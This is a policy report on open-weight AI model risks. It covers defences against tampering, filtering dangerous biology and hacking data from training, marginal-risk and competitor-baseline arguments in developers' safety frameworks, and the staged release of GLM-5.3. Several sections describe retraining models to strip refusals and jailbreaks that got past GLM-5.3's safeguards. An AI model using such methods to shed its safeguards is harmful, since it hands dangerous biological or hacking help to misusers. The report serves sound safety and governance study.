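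Their results show that a weak defence can look strong if the attack is limited or if the defence damages the model. A defence called Booster, tuned against a deliberately limited attack, cut one model's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no version of Booster kept the score below 0.82. Another defence, TAR, lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the defended model scored about 18% on the general test before anyone attacked it, compared with 45% for the undefended one. A model that has lost that much ability also gives worse answers to harmful requests.

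Most of these models had eight billion parameters or fewer. In early tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were no harder to tamper with.

### Leaving dangerous material out

Data filtering removes dangerous text before training begins. An attacker who retrains a filtered model has to find suitable material and teach it to the model, rather than just uncover hidden knowledge.

The main public test of filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the most heavily filtered model, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist biological vocabulary, which was 8–9% of documents. For another version, they used a small classifier to check the flagged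 documents in the last phase of training and restored those it classified as harmless, so only about 5% of documents were removed in that phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The researchers measured knowledge with public questions that stand in for dangerous biology without being hazardous. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so the researchers removed the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. On a harder version, in which the model never saw the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and on school and college biology.

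O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by circuit breaking withstood. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is a modest barrier. The attack used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They expect the shortage of good data to be the greater obstacle, and note that the stand-in dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. Actual hazardous data might be harder to assemble. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether a data shortage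 would stop anyone. Only one capable group has to succeed, since it can publish the altered model for others to use.

### Supplying the missing information

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two defences complement each other, but no combination of the defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text.

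This weakness matters more now that models routinely search the web, although the test probably overstates it. The researchers gave each model the exact passage it needed and wrote questions that a non-expert who had read it could easily answer. A real user has to find the passage first. If it is easy to find, the user could read it without a model's help. A project that draws on many scattered papers is harder, and a model that knows the field might search for them much better than one that doesn't, as human experts do. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody has directly tested this in large models.

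### Why filtering did little in gpt-oss

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss appear to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. The company cut several biology-related datasets by about half and removed hazardous text with filters it had built for GPT-4o. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not cut this way. After OpenAI trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering brought no "easy wins".

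| | *Deep Ignorance* | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | About 120 billion parameters |
| Text left out | Nearly all documents with specialist terms | About half of several biology datasets, plus text caught by older filters |
| Compared with | The same model trained on unfiltered text | o4-mini, a different model |
| Biology score | Near chance on the stricter test | In line with general ability |

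Both results can be true, mainly because removing half the text on a subject has a much smaller effect than removing nearly all of it. Suppose a model's knowledge of a topic rises by the same amount each time the relevant text doubles. Halving the text then lowers its knowledge by one such increment, while a filter that catches 98% of the text leaves a fiftieth of it and lowers its knowledge by between five and six increments. The assumption is crude, but models do tend to learn facts from repeated mentions, so they can still learn a frequently mentioned fact after half the mentions are removed.

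The comparison in *Deep Ignorance* was also better controlled. It changed only the data, so the data must account for the difference in knowledge. OpenAI compared two models that probably differed in other ways, any of which could have hidden a small effect. If o4-mini had also gone through the GPT-4o filters, the comparison tested only the halving. OpenAI's tests included troubleshooting, where a strong model can reason out an answer from general biology, while *Deep Ignorance* mostly tested recall of facts.

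Size could also explain some of the gap, since larger models may need fewer examples to learn something. An Anthropic experiment reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) had an intermediate result. Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data reduced the model's accuracy above chance on a test of harmful knowledge by a third. On a four-option test, that would be a fall from, say, 55% to 45%. The model kept its useful abilities, along with most of the harmful knowledge.

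### Finer filters

The most encouraging result of 2026 comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), which filters training data by token (a word or part of a word) instead of by document. A harmless article can contain one dangerous sentence, and a document filter can remove that sentence only by removing the whole article. Rathi and Radford trained a classifier to mark individual tokens and hid those tokens from the model during training. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because models small enough for the experiment have no dangerous abilities to remove.

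The method worked better on larger models. The largest, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about a thirtieth. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much text as undoing a leading method of "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge after training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, say that fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. A safeguard that takes 13 times as much text to undo may therefore still be easy to remove.

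Rathi and Radford also added errors to the classifier's labels and found that the first few did the most damage to the filter. This fits the gpt-oss result, since a developer that halves its biology data leaves in as much dangerous text as a filter that misses half the dangerous passages. They warn that the trend with size could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a skill from the few examples the filter misses. Their largest model is hundreds of times smaller than the leading open-weight ones.

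A filter that catches nearly all dangerous text also discards a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that caught 98% of its target but removed more than 8% of the training data, and only 44% of what it removed was target text. The paper favours having the developer steer dangerous knowledge into a chosen part of the model during training, then delete that part. In earlier work, such methods still worked when half of the harmful examples were not labelled as harmful.

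The loss of harmless text also matters commercially because the medical and biological researchers who would miss it are valuable customers. Rathi and Radford suggest that a closed developer could give the public a filtered model and vetted users an unfiltered one. An open-weight developer could do the same only by keeping the unfiltered model closed.

Filtering can extend the safeguard lifetime, because a published model without the dangerous ability doesn't count as an open-weight equivalent. But the extension lasts only until another developer publishes an equally capable unfiltered model, or until someone retrains a filtered one to restore the ability. Filtering also can't withhold knowledge that downloadable models already have, including much of what the virology tests measure. It could still keep open-weight models from gaining the rare expertise in which they trail closed models,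 if all the leading open-weight developers adopted it.

### Why hacking is harder to filter

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that a model can get only from a small share of the documents. Much of the biology that worries experts fits that description. A developer can remove papers on enhancing viruses and still have a model that explains cell division and helps with most medical questions.

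Hacking skill has no such boundary separating it from ordinary programming skill. A model that can follow a large program and spot where it mishandles memory can repair the fault or exploit it. Removing the text that teaches this would also remove much of what makes the model good at programming, which is one of the main reasons people pay for these models. Bengio and colleagues use coding as their example of the conflict between safety and usefulness. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive work. A developer could leave out collections of exploits and attack manuals, but a capable programmer, human or AI, can reconstruct much of their content from ordinary documentation.

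Models can also learn to hack through reinforcement learning on ordinary software tasks, without any text that a filter could catch. Such training may explain much of GLM-5.3's improvement at exploiting flaws. A model that lacks a hacking technique can experiment while someone is using it, whereas a model that lacks a fact about a virus would need a laboratory to experiment.

Removing only some of the hacking data from a model's training may achieve little. Moonshot reports doing this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, yet the model still matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. But this did not test filtering from the start, since the base model had already learned to program and its predecessor could already attack networks.

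## Justifying a release by what is already open

If anyone can already download a model with a dangerous ability, a developer can argue that releasing another one adds little risk. Open-weight developers can use this argument to defend publishing weights, and several closed developers have written versions of it into their safety policies. The argument is strong for a model that is no more capable than existing open models and no easier to get or run. It is weaker when every developer allows itself a small increase in risk, because the increases add up.

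### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to a stated baseline, whereas absolute risk is the total. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method for assessing marginal risk. The paper responded to studies that showed an open model could help with something harmful, but not that it helped more than existing tools did. For example, an open language model could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but so could the internet.

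Their method has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk there would be without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add to that risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

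Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They also applied the steps to two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, some of these models ran on a phone, and the existing defences were weak.

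The first of these judgements assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools for finding flaws. That was reasonable in February 2024, but by late 2026 an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could build working Firefox exploits from published security fixes. A finding of low marginal risk applies to the models and defences of its time, so the assessment needs repeating as both change.

The choice of baseline matters even more. In steps 2 and 3, Kapoor and colleagues compare a world with open models to one without them, to see what open models add as a group. A developer preparing a release usually asks what one more model adds to those already published. That effect is nearly always smaller, and a series of small effects can hide a large combined one.

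Kapoor and colleagues also warn that their method is not a complete guide to release decisions. It doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI used this kind of reasoning when it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Because users can retrain an open-weight model, testing only the released version would have missed much of the danger. Wallace and colleagues therefore tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could, as an attacker might.

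They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could do a lot of extra training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The test covered biology and hacking but left out self-improvement, the third risk OpenAI tracks, because the model was not close to a dangerous level in that area.

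For biology, Wallace and colleagues rewarded the model for answering harmful requests and trained it to search the web as it reasoned. They also trained it on specialist datasets, including one of laboratory protocols into which OpenAI's o3 had inserted errors for the model to find. For hacking, they gave it a command line and a web browser and trained it on 264 competition exercises.

They compared the result with a version of o3 that did not refuse, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get by bypassing a closed model's safeguards. They also compared it with three competing open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

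| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point ahead | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Behind | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on creating biological threats | Behind | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Behind | Clearly ahead |
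| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About level | 3–5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |

The retrained model scored below o3 on every hacking test. Neither model could complete any of five simulated networks without hints, and the extra training made little difference. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the retrained model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

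OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that doing so might add slightly to the biological ability already available. Its absolute argument was that even the retrained model was generally weaker than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level. Its marginal argument was that existing open-weight models were nearly as good as the retrained model. The paper supports only the absolute argument for hacking, because o3 was the only other model in those tests.

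The absolute argument was available because the best open-weight models were still fairly weak. By April 2026, open-weight models had passed o3's score on virology questions, so a developer releasing a leading model now can no longer rely on a comparison with o3. If its model reached the "High" level, the developer would have to justify the release by its marginal risk or its benefits.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give the open-weight rivals the same retraining or tools as gpt-oss, so the comparison underestimates what an attacker could do with those rivals. This strengthens the case that gpt-oss added little, since retrained rivals would probably have scored closer to it or above it. But it also means that the best open models were already more dangerous than the test showed.

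Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Compressed to four bits per parameter, gpt-oss-120b takes up about 60 gigabytes, which fits on two top gaming graphics cards. DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, needs at least eleven of them. Two models can therefore have equal scores even though many more people can run one than the other.

### Rivals as a baseline at closed developers

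Closed developers can use the same reasoning to weaken safeguards on their own services. They can argue that blocking dangerous help protects nobody if a rival's model offers the same help without restrictions. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025 and that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models as a baseline.

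| Company | Date of wording | Role of other developers' models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Can help justify going ahead, subject to disclosure and sometimes board approval |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Can justify weaker safeguards if a rival's dangerous system lacks comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Can justify weaker protection of a model's weights if public models are about as capable and less protected |
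| Meta | February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | The company considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | The company looks for material help beyond public research and existing tools, which may include other models |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most explicit clause. It allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" ability and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when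 OpenAI introduced it. In May 2026, OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival constrains a developer somewhat when the rival's model is also closed, but very little when its weights are open. Users can remove an open model's refusals and run it without filters, so almost any safeguard on a closed service would be stronger.

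Anthropic has changed its position more than once. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen restrictions because of a rival only in an extreme emergency. The broader *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to, on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would be small. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

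Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, does not contain that clause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include maintaining or improving its existing safeguards, which are meant to keep its models from helping with known types of chemical and biological weapons. If it keeps to that plan, an open-weight model with the same knowledge would not be a reason to remove those safeguards.

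Marginal risk still has a role in the new policy. If Anthropic finds that the industry poses a high risk, and goes ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, it must publish a comparison with competitors and explain how it affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to encourage regulation. When its small contribution is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the company's risk report.

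Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI partly welcomes the policy update because it prefers honesty about such constraints to promises a company won't keep, but it worries that other developers will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

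Meta's definition raises a different problem. Suppose two developers publish equally dangerous models in the same week, and someone uses one of them to cause a catastrophe. Each developer can say that the attack would have happened without its model, so on a literal reading neither model is critical. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who gets a fatal disease after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have caused it. No single mine was necessary for the disease, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all the mine operators liable. The researchers suggest that AI companies could face similar claims, especially if a company recognised a risk, put safeguards in place and later removed them because a rival had none.

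Comparison with rivals is easier to defend when a company is deciding how well to secure a model's weights. A thief gains little by stealing them if equally capable weights are free to download, so strong security mainly protects the company's business. Williams and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies compare their models with open ones when setting security measures. It is less clear whether the code allows this for safeguards on what a model does.

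### When the argument holds

A release, or a weaker safeguard, leaves total misuse risk unchanged only if five conditions hold. The existing open model must be equally capable at the dangerous task, and would-be misusers must be able to get and use it just as easily. The release or weaker safeguard must not attract new misusers, give misusers a harmful combination of models, or make the capability available sooner. Williams and colleagues examine three related conditions. They consider it questionable that misusers know about the riskier model and can switch to it easily, and unlikely that a second model gives them no extra help.

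It is hard to establish that an open model is as capable as a closed one, since developers can be unsure what even their own models can do. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether it had crossed the threshold that required them. A company knows less about its rivals' models, and may have to rely on scores the rivals published as advertising. Public benchmarks are likely to make open-weight models look more capable than they are, because these models do better on them than on private ones. Going by the 17-benchmark comparison, a closed developer that relied on public scores could conclude about four months too early that an open equivalent existed.

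Whether two models are equal also depends on the skill being compared. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, which might justify treating the two as equal at attacking networks, but not at writing exploits, where there is much less evidence.

The releases of late 2026 show that the comparison can be unclear even for ordinary work. When Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for four weeks. Kimi was ahead on several public tests, including command-line work (63.3 to 46.2). Ergo led on Amazon's private software tasks (65.4 to 58.6) and on a set of very long tasks (20.5 to 13.1). These tests don't measure dangerous skills, and Amazon's own tasks may favour its own model. But open-weight models have been weakest at long attacks, so Ergo's lead on long tasks would matter if it carried over to hacking. Anyone claiming that Ergo added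 nothing to the open frontier would need to test that directly.

Open-weight models are often harder to use than closed ones, even though anyone can download them. The largest need dozens of gaming cards or rented hardware, while a closed model needs only an account. If a closed developer removes its filters because a three-trillion-parameter open model can already do what they block, it gives that ability to people who could not have set up the open model. Releasing a small open-weight model that matches a large one also widens access, because many more people can run it, even though its test scores don't advance the frontier.

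A popular service could also bring in new misusers, since some people may not know that a more permissive model exists and others may use whatever they already pay for. The argument for relaxing safeguards assumes that nearly all dangerous users who are blocked would move to an open-weight model, but how many would is an empirical question. The argument is even weaker for accidental harm. Williams and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that harms users' mental health. The number of people harmed depends on how many use it, so a second unsafe chatbot adds to the total even if the first is just as bad.

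A new release can help a misuser even if it is worse than an existing model on most tests, because models have different strengths and can be used together. In Reflection AI's biology tests, a different open-weight model led on each of molecular biology, human pathogens and virology, so someone with all three could put each question to the model strongest in that subject. A misuser can also split a project, giving the harmless-looking parts to a strong closed model and the rest to an open one. How much combining models helps in practice probably depends on the task. In SecureBio's refusal tests, one permissive model already answered nearly all the dangerous prompts, so adding others made little difference.

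The lag matters most for timing. An open-weight model usually follows within months, so a closed developer can nearly always argue that an unrestricted equivalent is on its way. Anthropic's former clause came close to allowing this argument, since it covered rivals that were about to pass a threshold. But if a developer removes its safeguards in March because it expects an open equivalent in July, it gives up four months of protection. The developer can avoid this loss by waiting until someone has published the equivalent.

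An open-weight model that slightly exceeds the frontier also makes an ability available sooner, though perhaps not by much. If a rival would have published an equal model two months later, the release adds two months of availability. For the same reason, if other developers continue, withholding a model only delays the ability until one of them releases an equal model. A release that only matches the frontier can also make new abilities available sooner, because other developers can study the model and train it further.

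The argument is strongest for a large open-weight model that is no better than an existing one of similar size. It is weaker for a closed service with hundreds of millions of users, where relaxing safeguards is likely to change access and the number of people exposed.

### Many small steps

Even accurate comparisons can allow a dangerous capability to grow substantially through small steps. Suppose twelve developers publish models one after another, each 3% more capable at some dangerous task than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its model is barely ahead of what people could already download, but by the twelfth release the open frontier has risen by about 43% (1.03^12 ≈ 1.43). After 24 releases, it is about double its starting level.

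A series of releases could push open models to OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" levels without any single large jump. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep". For this reason, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, whose own method compares a new model with those already open, advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

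The calculation treats ability as a stand-in for risk, but risk may rise unevenly. Suppose a novice can complete an attack only with a model at least 30% better than the best one available before the twelve releases began. The ninth release reaches that threshold, although it is just 3% better than the eighth. A developer would miss this large increase in risk if it compared only test scores, which would show another small improvement.

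Imprecise tests make the problem worse. Some margins of error in OpenAI's test were several percentage points wide. If a developer publishes whenever it finds no clear difference from existing models, a less precise test makes that rule easier to satisfy. A safer rule would require the developer to show that any increase over existing models is below a fixed limit, so that uncertainty counts against release. This would prevent noise from hiding a large increase, but small increases could still add up over successive releases.

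The open frontier has sometimes moved in large steps. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's ExploitBench score in about two months, and a careful comparison with existing open models would have flagged that jump. Small gains adding up over time are more plausible in biological knowledge. On Reflection AI's human pathogen test, the best of the thirteen open-weight models was about 13 points ahead of the worst, but the steps in between were two or three points, which a developer could easily miss.

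One remedy is to fix the baseline. If developers agreed that no open-weight model should be more than 10% better at the dangerous task than the best one available in January, the fourth release in the example would break the rule, because it is almost 13% better than the January model. Anthropic uses a fixed baseline in one of its danger thresholds, for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic considers what a well-resourced team could do with the model that would otherwise require a rare specialist, "in a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023".

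The main objection is that a fixed baseline can forbid releases that would add almost no risk. Suppose five developers ignore the 10% limit, and the best downloadable model is now 16% above the January baseline. A sixth developer has an otherwise similar model that is 12% above it. The limit forbids the sixth release, even though anyone can already download something better. Blocking it deprives researchers and businesses of a model they could have used, but barely hinders attackers. A fixed limit also puts developers who follow it at a disadvantage to those who don't.

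A stricter version of the moving baseline avoids some of this. Developers could publish any model that does no better on dangerous tasks than an existing open one, with no margin for small increases. If everyone followed this rule, the twelve-step climb could not happen, and the sixth developer could still publish. But the least cautious developer would still set the standard, because one release that ignores the rule raises the limit for everyone else. Williams and colleagues describe this as a race to the bottom, and point out that an airline could hardly ask a regulator for weaker safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

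A developer can also use the two baselines for different decisions. Comparing a model with today's open models helps show whether withholding it would prevent any harm. Comparison with a fixed date shows how far the total risk has risen, and therefore how much governments and defenders need to do about it. Anthropic has adopted part of this approach by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its own contribution to the total is limited. Disclosure alone does not stop the total from rising, because a company can publish such a finding and still release the model.

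## Whether developers withhold weights when a model becomes dangerous

The clearest case of an open-weight developer withholding weights because of a model's hacking ability was a delay of about two weeks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, delayed the weights for safety work and published them before the end of the month. Meta and Alibaba have kept the weights of some of their strongest models private, but both also had commercial reasons.

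### The GLM-5.3 delay

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 found software flaws about as well as Claude Mythos 5 but was weaker at turning them into working attacks. It was still far ahead of other open-weight models at building attacks, so Z.ai could not argue that people could already download something equivalent.

Z.ai planned to give the model to a select group of launch partners first and widen access later, according to Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen. It would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. Only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions, through a "trusted access" programme. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told the reporters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying the release of weights.

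It is unclear who the launch partners were, but they may have included some of the teams that had been searching real software for flaws with Z.ai since GLM-5.2. According to Yicai's report on *GLM-5.3*, there were more than ten such teams, including Tsinghua University, the security company Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu laboratory. They found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects and rated 1,097 of them medium or high severity.

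The partners' exclusive access ended on 19 August, five days after the announcement, when Z.ai opened GLM-5.3 to paying customers, according to Phoenix Technology's report on *GLM-5.3*. Z.ai released the weights on 28 August, according to IT Home's account of the *GLM-5.3* release, though the Italian firm Noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the upload to 25 August.

Z.ai said it had spent the two weeks on a comprehensive safety evaluation. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, does not describe the tests, the results or any changes the company made in response. The main hacking scores on the card are the same as those Z.ai announced on 14 August. It seems more likely that the company left the model's hacking ability alone than that it reduced the ability without updating the scores, since it was promoting the model as a tool for defenders.

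The model's safeguards may have changed more than its abilities. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model with that training but without the screening and monitoring systems.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and Claude's safeguards include filters outside the model, which anyone running a downloaded model can leave out. Part of the difference may therefore come from publishing the weights rather than from careless training.

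Donweb's *GLM-5.3* reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai released, built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. The difference could easily be due to chance. If the result holds for other software, an open-weight model had roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits less than five months after Anthropic first gave selected organisations access to it.

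### The licence and the smaller model

GLM-5.3's licence is close to the standard MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell software almost freely. According to Noze, it adds a condition for companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates took in more than $10 billion over any twelve months, it must pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers.

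The condition affects a handful of cloud companies. It could improve safety a little, because they could offer the model to millions of people, and a review might push them to add filters. But a criminal group has no reason to obey the licence, and smaller hosting companies don't need a review. The condition also gives Z.ai some power over the companies best placed to undercut its service.

Z.ai was less cautious with GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 321 billion parameters compared with the full model's 753 billion. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai had released Flash's weights under the MIT licence while still withholding the full model's. By 2 September, Hugging Face had recorded 441,348 downloads of Flash and 94,403 of the full model. If the safety evaluation covered only the full model, it missed the version with more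 downloads.

### Moonshot's release of Kimi K3

A month earlier, Moonshot AI had released the weights of Kimi K3 after a public warning about the model's safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI reported on 23 July that the safeguards had not stopped the model from attempting exploits or attacks. Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 27 July. By August, DeepLearning.AI was describing Kimi K3 as the leading open-weight model.

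| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 16 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 |
| Weights | Promised by 27 July | 25 or 28 August |
| Time from launch to weights | 11 days, if Moonshot kept to its date | 11 to 14 days |
| Published US government test | Four days before the promised date | About three weeks after the weights |
| Selected partners first | No such stage announced | Yes, for five days |

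The two companies gave very different explanations for waiting to publish their weights, but they waited about equally long after launch. Preparing weights for publication may take a week or two anyway, so Z.ai's safety work may have added little or no delay.

Moonshot's decision is also easier to defend because Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking in the same government tests. Z.ai took more precautions than Moonshot but published the more dangerous model.

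### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published their framework for managing the risks of frontier open-weight models. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

| Zone | Judgement | Recommended decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that someone has altered to remove safeguards | Publish the weights, document the model and watch for harm |
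| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra safeguards | Release in stages, or limit access to vetted researchers, approved users or a hosted service |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, such as one for biological threats or cyberattacks | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

A developer assigns the zone by weighing where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together create more risk than society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish in March but acceptable in September, if defenders had fixed the relevant software in between.

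Tse and colleagues recommend stricter thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. A closed developer can judge its model with filters and monitoring in place, but an open-weight developer should attack its own model to find out what a well-resourced team could get out of the weights through further training. Releases that would exceed the closed frontier need the most intensive testing, including outside audits, while models well below it need only simple checks.

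The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.ai did release the model in stages, but the last stage was a full release of the weights, and Z.ai had not shown that the model was in the green zone. A month later, Fasano and colleagues easily bypassed its refusals. The case therefore shows how to stage a release but not how to decide whether to release the weights.

The framework consists of non-binding recommendations, and it does not include a promise by Z.ai to apply them to its next model. It gives no formula for combining the four factors, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. It also leaves the decision with the developer that wants to publish the model. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not take part in writing the framework.

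The framework still gives critics a standard to hold Z.ai to, because the company has now endorsed the view that some models are too dangerous to publish. The next test of that commitment may be its delayed larger model, GLM-5.5.

### Meta, Alibaba and the cost of openness

Meta was once the best-known advocate of open weights. In July 2024 it published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, then its largest model. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, its strongest model at the time, without publishing the weights.

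The change may not be permanent. On 30 July 2026, a Yicai headline described Zuckerberg as loudly supporting open models and tied this to Meta's finances. The company's free cash flow had fallen 91% in the second quarter, to $784 million.

Alibaba similarly withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max in November, although it said it had also cut hacking data from the model's training. If the cut made the model safer to publish, withholding the weights looks more like a business decision. But Alibaba may have doubted that the cut worked, since a similar one did not stop Kimi K3.1 Pro from matching Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks.

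Chinese developers have a growing commercial reason to withhold weights, whether or not a model is dangerous. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any hosting company can sell access to it for less, which makes it hard for the developer to sustain higher prices. That mattered less when Chinese companies were charging very little to win customers, but Yicai reports that their average price for a million tokens of output rose from about 12.2 yuan in early 2025 to 21.9 yuan in the second quarter of 2026.

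Even Z.ai's short delay had commercial value. For six to nine days, customers could get GLM-5.3 only from Z.ai, whose coding subscriptions cost $18 to $168 a month. Calling a model too capable to release immediately is also good advertising, although KrASIA reports that Z.ai's shares fell 3.6% on the day of the announcement.

A developer's motive for withholding weights affects how long the restriction lasts and what it covers. A company protecting its revenue will sell a dangerous function to anyone who pays, and may publish the weights once a newer model has replaced the old one. A company worried about misuse would restrict that function for paying customers too, and would keep an old model private for as long as it was dangerous. Z.ai's trusted-access programme was the kind of step a company worried about misuse would take, but Z.ai undid most of its effect by publishing the weights two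 weeks later.

### What governments have done

The US government has so far done more to test open-weight models than to restrict their publication. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised monitoring these models for danger but not yet restricting them, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged their development. Axios reported that by August 2026 the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as they approached the ability of closed ones.

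CAISI's assessments warn defenders, but they don't prevent a release. CAISI published its report on Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights, and the report did not change Moonshot's plans. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, when anyone could already download the model. The November chip rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to train such models in the first place, but it applies regardless of how dangerous a particular model is.

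The United States has some influence over distribution because an American company, Hugging Face, hosts many of the weights. Tse and colleagues consider hosting sites a natural place for identity checks and monitoring. But if the US government ordered Hugging Face to remove a model, Chinese sites such as ModelScope could still offer it.

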